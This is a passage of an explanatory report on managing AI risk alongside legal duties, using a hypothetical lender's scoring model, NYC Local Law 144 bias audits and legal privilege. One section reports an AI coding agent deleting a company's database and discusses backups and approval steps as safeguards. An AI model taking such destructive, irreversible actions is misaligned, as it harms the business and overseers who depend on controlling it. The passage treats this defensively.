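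The estimates should come from people who know different parts of the problem. Touzet and colleagues recommend structured methods such as Delphi, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read a summary of the others' reasons and then revise their estimates. This makes it harder for a confident manager to sway the others. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to turn such estimates into probability distributions and combine them in a simulation.

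Running a simulation 10,000 times doesn't correct bad estimates, but it can make a guess look like a measurement. Touzet and colleagues warn that people tend to give precise-looking numbers too much weight. The lender should report its expected loss as "roughly $0.2 million to $1.7 million" and say which inputs are guesses.

For the rarest losses, the lender may have no sound basis for estimating a probability. In that case, Srivastava recommends working out the loss in a severe but plausible scenario and asking whether the organisation could withstand it, rather than inventing a VaR. If the lender has only $12 million available to absorb losses, a $13.5 million failure would ruin it, whether the yearly chance is 3% or 0.3%.

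## Where complying with the law and managing risk diverge

The hypothetical lender can use its loss estimates to decide how much to spend on protecting its own money, but not to determine what the law requires. One measure often helps with both risk management and compliance. For example, comparing refusal rates by age every month would reduce the lender's expected losses and help it defend a discrimination claim. But a company can still be exposed to large losses when it obeys every rule, and managing its own exposure sensibly doesn't guarantee that it complies with the law.

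### Whose harm counts

A company that accepts a risk normally expects to bear any loss itself, but with AI the loss often falls on someone else. Enríquez describes a company that wants to train a model on a small table listing five people's gender, age and taste in music. The company removes the names and accepts up to a 40% chance that someone could still identify a person in the table. Four of the five people are 20, including Sara, so someone who knows only her age has a 25% chance of picking her out, which is within the limit. But only one other person shares both her gender and her taste for metal, so someone who knows those two facts has a 50% chance, which is over the limit. Peter is the only 51-year-old, so his age alone is enough to identify him.

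The company could raise its limit to 60% and accept the risk to Sara, although she is the one who would lose her privacy. The new limit would not determine whether the GDPR applies to her data, because the GDPR covers data about anyone whom somebody is reasonably likely to identify. Engineers can still use the limit to find records that need more work.

Insurance can widen the gap between the company's loss and other people's. In another of Enríquez's examples, criminals tamper with the data behind a system that predicts cancer, and patients get wrong results. If the provider's insurer pays the claims, the provider may lose very little. A patient whose tumour is found a year late may get some money, but she has still missed a year of treatment.

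### Whether cost can justify leaving a risk in place

Monitoring detects a fault only after the model has started refusing people. Suppose the lender considers buying applicants' income data from a second supplier, so that its software can compare the two figures before refusing anyone. This would cost $400,000 a year and halve the chance of a serious failure. Suppose also that each failure causes 2,000 people to be wrongly refused, as the unread pension field did.

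| Yearly average | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 10% | 5% |
| Lender's expected loss | $650,000 | $325,000 |
| Cost of the control | $0 | $400,000 |
| Lender's total cost | $650,000 | $725,000 |
| Wrongful refusals | 200 | 100 |

The control saves the lender $325,000 a year but costs $400,000, so it is not worth buying if the lender counts only its own losses. The lender may still have to buy it once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to its model, because the Act requires design measures that reduce risk as far as technically feasible.

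The last row of the table doesn't affect the lender's total. The control prevents an average of 100 wrongful refusals a year, so it is worth buying overall if each of those applicants would otherwise lose more than $750 without compensation. That is a small amount, given that someone who borrows $10,000 for three years at 13% elsewhere, instead of 8% from the lender, pays about $850 more in interest.

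Even for the lender alone, the case against the control is fairly weak. Its engineers put the yearly chance of failure between 5% and 20%, and the control would pay for itself if that chance were above about 12%. The lender also has only $12 million to absorb losses, so a $13.5 million loss would ruin it. Halving the chance of such a loss, from 3% to 1.5% a year, might well be worth $75,000 to its owners.

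The lender could try to account for the law by including in its calculation the fine it expects for leaving out the control. With a 2% yearly chance of a $4 million fine, the expected fine is $80,000 a year, and the control is just about worth its cost. With a 1% chance, it isn't. Whether the lender obeyed the law would then depend on how often the authority inspects. An authority that found this calculation in the lender's files would probably treat the breach as deliberate and impose a larger fine.

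No court has settled how far "technically feasible" allows for cost, so the lender should ask its lawyers what the duty requires. Their answer should not depend on how likely the lender is to be caught violating it.

### A yearly audit of software that keeps changing

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how a legal test can differ from continuous monitoring. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, reports that in July 2023 the city became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received the required notices.

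Suppose an auditor tests a tool in January and the vendor updates it in March, after which women score lower. Under New York's law, the employer can rely on the January audit until the following January. An employer that wanted to manage the risk would test the new version before using it and then compare results every month. Some laws require even less than New York's. Colorado, for instance, dropped a duty to look for discrimination before the duty took effect.

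The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from discrimination law, US employers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, though it might face a discrimination claim under other laws. The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it wouldn't have tested for the age discrimination that Mobley alleges against Workday.

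For tools that give each candidate a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are otherwise distributed. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, but the top 20 scorers could still all be men. If the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview. Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, which sells such audits, though readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

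The city's rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). Employers that use the same vendor's tool may pool their data, but an employer that contributes 200 applicants to a pool of 100,000 learns almost nothing about how the tool treats its own applicants.

### What 155 students found

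For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students looked for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

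| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The law applies only to some hiring software, so the roughly 95% that hadn't were not necessarily breaking it. It covers a tool if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each says it makes decisions. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city.

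If the students found no audit for an employer, the employer might also use no AI, be waiting for an auditor, or have posted the audit somewhere they didn't look. Compliance could have been anywhere from about 5%, if all 267 employers hiring in the city used tools that the law covers, to 100%, if only 14 did. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer has broken the law or never had to follow it.

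The sample leans towards employers of graduates, and the students searched only a few months after the law took effect, so the figures may not describe supermarkets or employers today. But the problem of interpretation would arise with any sample, because the law lets employers decide whether it covers them without having to tell anyone their decision.

### The state's audit and the changes in 2026

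The New York State Comptroller audits public bodies and can ask for records that students can't. In December 2025, the Comptroller reported on how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, so the auditors tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline. Three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that a hotline worker told one caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. A small number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

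The auditors also rechecked 32 companies that DCWP had reviewed. DCWP had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors and public posting. Some companies may have had several. But all 32 came from lists of employers that had published audits, so even employers that tried to comply may often have fallen short.

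DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why it received so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without them, or investigate all the potential violations the auditors found. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells bias audits, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

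*Null Compliance* says the law gives DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint, while the Comptroller concluded that DCWP may do so but rarely does. The Comptroller seems more likely to be right, since DCWP blamed a lack of resources rather than a lack of power.

Enforcement may become stricter. DCWP has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The department also has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires the city to study how such tools affect its own employees, but adds no duties for private employers.

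### A coding agent that the AI Act barely regulates

Suppose the lender's engineers use an AI agent to write and install updates to its loan software. The agent makes no decisions about applicants, so it isn't a high-risk system under the AI Act. The Act requires the lender to support its staff's AI literacy and places duties on the underlying model's supplier, but it doesn't require the lender to test the agent, keep its logs or be able to switch it off. The US guidance on model risk excludes such agents, and supervisors don't enforce that guidance.

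The agent could still stop the lender's business by deleting its database. An agent deleted PocketOS's database, but the company got its data back. If the lender couldn't recover its records, it might need a month to rebuild them from bank statements and emails. During that time it couldn't make loans and might not know who owed it money. If this would cost $15 million and had a 5% chance of happening each year, the expected loss would be $750,000 a year, more than the $650,000 for the scoring model.

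Suppose a restaurant uses software to rank 30 applicants for two jobs as waiters. The software is high-risk under the Act because it helps choose employees, even though the restaurant could probably survive any mistake it makes. The classification makes sense, because a biased tool can seriously harm the people it rejects, and the same vendor may sell it to thousands of restaurants. The Act's categories are meant to protect people's health, safety and rights, so they don't rank the threats to a company's survival.

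Other laws fill part of the gap. If the lender is a bank, DORA covers the agent as part of the bank's technology. The GDPR requires any company to protect personal data from accidental loss and to be able to restore access to it promptly. But a compliance team that ranks the lender's AI systems by AI Act category would put the coding agent near the bottom, along with the spam filter.

The most useful precautions are quite cheap. The lender could give the agent a copy of the database to work on and require an engineer's approval before it changes the real one. It should also keep a backup that the agent's login can't reach, and practise restoring the database from it. The backup matters more than the approval step, because approval takes time and engineers who get 50 requests a day may stop reading them.

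### When a risk assessment becomes evidence

Suppose an engineer at the lender writes in January: "If the supplier changes its format, the model may read pensions as zero. We have no check for this." The note is ideal for colleagues because it names the cause, the effect and the missing control. But if the lender does nothing and the failure happens in June, a lawyer for the refused pensioners can use the note to show that the lender foresaw the harm. That helps prove carelessness, and in some places it increases the penalty. In Colorado, a company that knowingly breaks the new AI law loses the 60 days it would otherwise have to fix the violation.

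Local Law 144 creates a similar problem for employers, because an audit showing a low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue. Of the 386 ratios in the audits that *Null Compliance* examined, only nine were below 0.8. Either nearly all the tools were fairly even-handed, or employers with bad results kept them private. Auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), supported the second explanation. According to *Null Compliance*, they said many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and several said clients had paid for a required audit and then declined to post it.

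An employer that looked only at its own expected losses might break the law and hide the audit, because the maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing one, and a discrimination case can cost far more. *Null Compliance* points out that no federal body has offered employers a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability for what they reveal in an audit required by local law. A safe harbour limited to employers that publish bad results and promptly fix the tool would make disclosure less costly. Without the requirement to fix the tool, an employer could publish a terrible ratio every year and keep using the tool unchanged.

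### What legal privilege protects

Companies often try to reduce the danger by involving lawyers. Legal privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer if their purpose is to get legal advice. DLA Piper suggests that employers ask outside lawyers for a "privileged review" of their bias audits, to find and fix gaps before a regulator finds them. Privilege can protect the lawyers' opinion of an audit, but not the audit itself, since the law requires the employer to publish a summary of its results.

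Privilege has several other limits:

- **It doesn't cover facts.** The engineer's email to a lawyer may be privileged, but she would still have to answer truthfully in court if someone asked whether the check existed.
- **It depends on the purpose.** Copying a lawyer into an ordinary engineering report doesn't make the report privileged.
- **Sharing can end it.** A company that sends a privileged assessment to a customer or an insurer may lose the protection.
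- **It varies between countries.** In the European Commission's competition investigations, for example, communications with a company's own in-house lawyers aren't protected.

The US bank Capital One ran into the second limit after a data breach in 2019. Its outside lawyers had commissioned a report on the breach from the security firm Mandiant, and the bank argued that the report was protected as preparation for lawsuits. A federal court ordered the bank to hand it over in 2020. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for this kind of work, and the court found that the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons even without the lawsuits. The court's reasoning would also apply to most AI risk assessments, because companies need them to run their systems safely.

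Keeping everything privileged would also make the assessment less useful. Engineers can't fix a fault described in a document that only the legal department may read. And the AI Act requires the lender, as the provider of a high-risk system, to document its risk management and show that documentation to authorities on request. The lender has more choice about what to record for the coding agent, but without records it would struggle to show that it had been careful.

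It is probably safest to keep two documents. Engineers use the technical record to describe the fault, the evidence, the decision and the date of the repair, without guessing whether anything is illegal, and they put legal questions to a lawyer in a separate document. The most damaging record is one that describes a serious risk but no response to it. If the January note had included "Alert on zero incomes installed on 3 February", it would have helped the lender even if the alert later failed.

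### Whether impact assessments have become checklists

Enríquez thinks most legal assessments don't manage risk at all. In Enríquez's view, data protection impact assessments, which the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data, have mostly become a "checklist placebo", and the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessments could become one too. The term fits a form that reassures a company without changing its systems. Enríquez mainly blames untrained risk managers who rely on coloured risk matrices, and says the standards provide useful criteria but no data or models.

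The lender's assessment might include the question "Could the system discriminate?", with the answer "Yes, medium risk, mitigated by human oversight". That completes the assessment, but nobody has counted how many refusals loan officers overturned. A useful answer would include the numbers, for example that officers reviewed 400 of last month's 8,000 refusals and reversed six.

Enríquez did not survey how many assessments are this empty, so "mostly" is an informed opinion. The proposed remedy could also mislead a board. The value at risk in Enríquez's own example came out too low, and such a number could be as falsely reassuring as a yellow square.

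The best argument for legal duties is that they secure a budget and set a minimum standard. By the lender's own calculation, the second data supplier wasn't worth paying for. If the law requires one, the risk manager no longer has to argue for the $75,000 every year, and competitors can't save money by going without. A checklist also helps a small company that has never thought about a particular failure, because someone there has to at least read the question about it.

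New York's experience supports this only partly. Local Law 144 created work for auditors and made public some information that applicants wouldn't otherwise have had. But there were only 18 audits from 391 employers, and *Null Compliance* concludes that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination. New York lacked a clear scope and an authority that checks compliance, both of which a minimum standard seems to need.

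### One record with three owners

A company can combine legal duties and loss estimates by keeping a single record for each risk scenario. Three people own different parts of it. For the lender's pension scenario, it might look like this:

| Owner | What the owner records | What the owner decides |
|---|---|---|
| Head of data (operational) | The supplier could change its format; the yearly chance of a serious failure is 5% to 20% | When to switch the model off, and who processes applications by hand |
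| Compliance lawyer (legal) | Duties on discrimination, accurate data and risk reduction; about 2,000 people could lose a loan | Which options are unlawful, and whom to notify |
| Finance director (financial) | $3.5 million in direct costs, and a 30% chance of another $10 million | How much to hold in cash and how much to insure |

The compliance lawyer also records the applicants' losses, since the finance director has little reason to count them. Privileged advice stays in a separate file.

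The lender then treats its legal duties as fixed limits and removes every option that would break the law, however much money it would save. Where the law gives no number, the lawyer has to propose one, such as a maximum difference of one percentage point between age groups in the rate of wrongful refusals, and write down the reasons. Next, the lender looks for the cheapest way to stay within the limits. It spends more than that only where the reduction in expected losses, including applicants' losses, is worth the cost.

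The second data supplier is worth less if the lender buys monitoring first. Monitoring, for $200,000 a year, would halve the chance of failure, to 5%. Adding the second supplier would halve it again, which saves the lender only another $162,500 and prevents about 50 more wrongful refusals a year. At $400,000, the second supplier is worth buying only if each wrongly refused applicant would lose more than $4,750. If the lawyer concludes that the law doesn't require the second supplier, the lender would probably do better to spend the money on protecting its database from the coding agent.

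There is very little evidence that joint records work better than separate ones. Enríquez's combined scenario is hypothetical, Dhiman's combined set of controls is untested, and the EU's rules on labelling banks' losses have applied only since September 2026. The case for joint records rests mainly on the reasoning that separate records make double counting and gaps more likely.

A company can test its own record with little effort. The lender could copy its system, move the pension field without telling anyone, and measure how long it takes for an alert to go off and all three owners to find out. In the original failure, that took five months.
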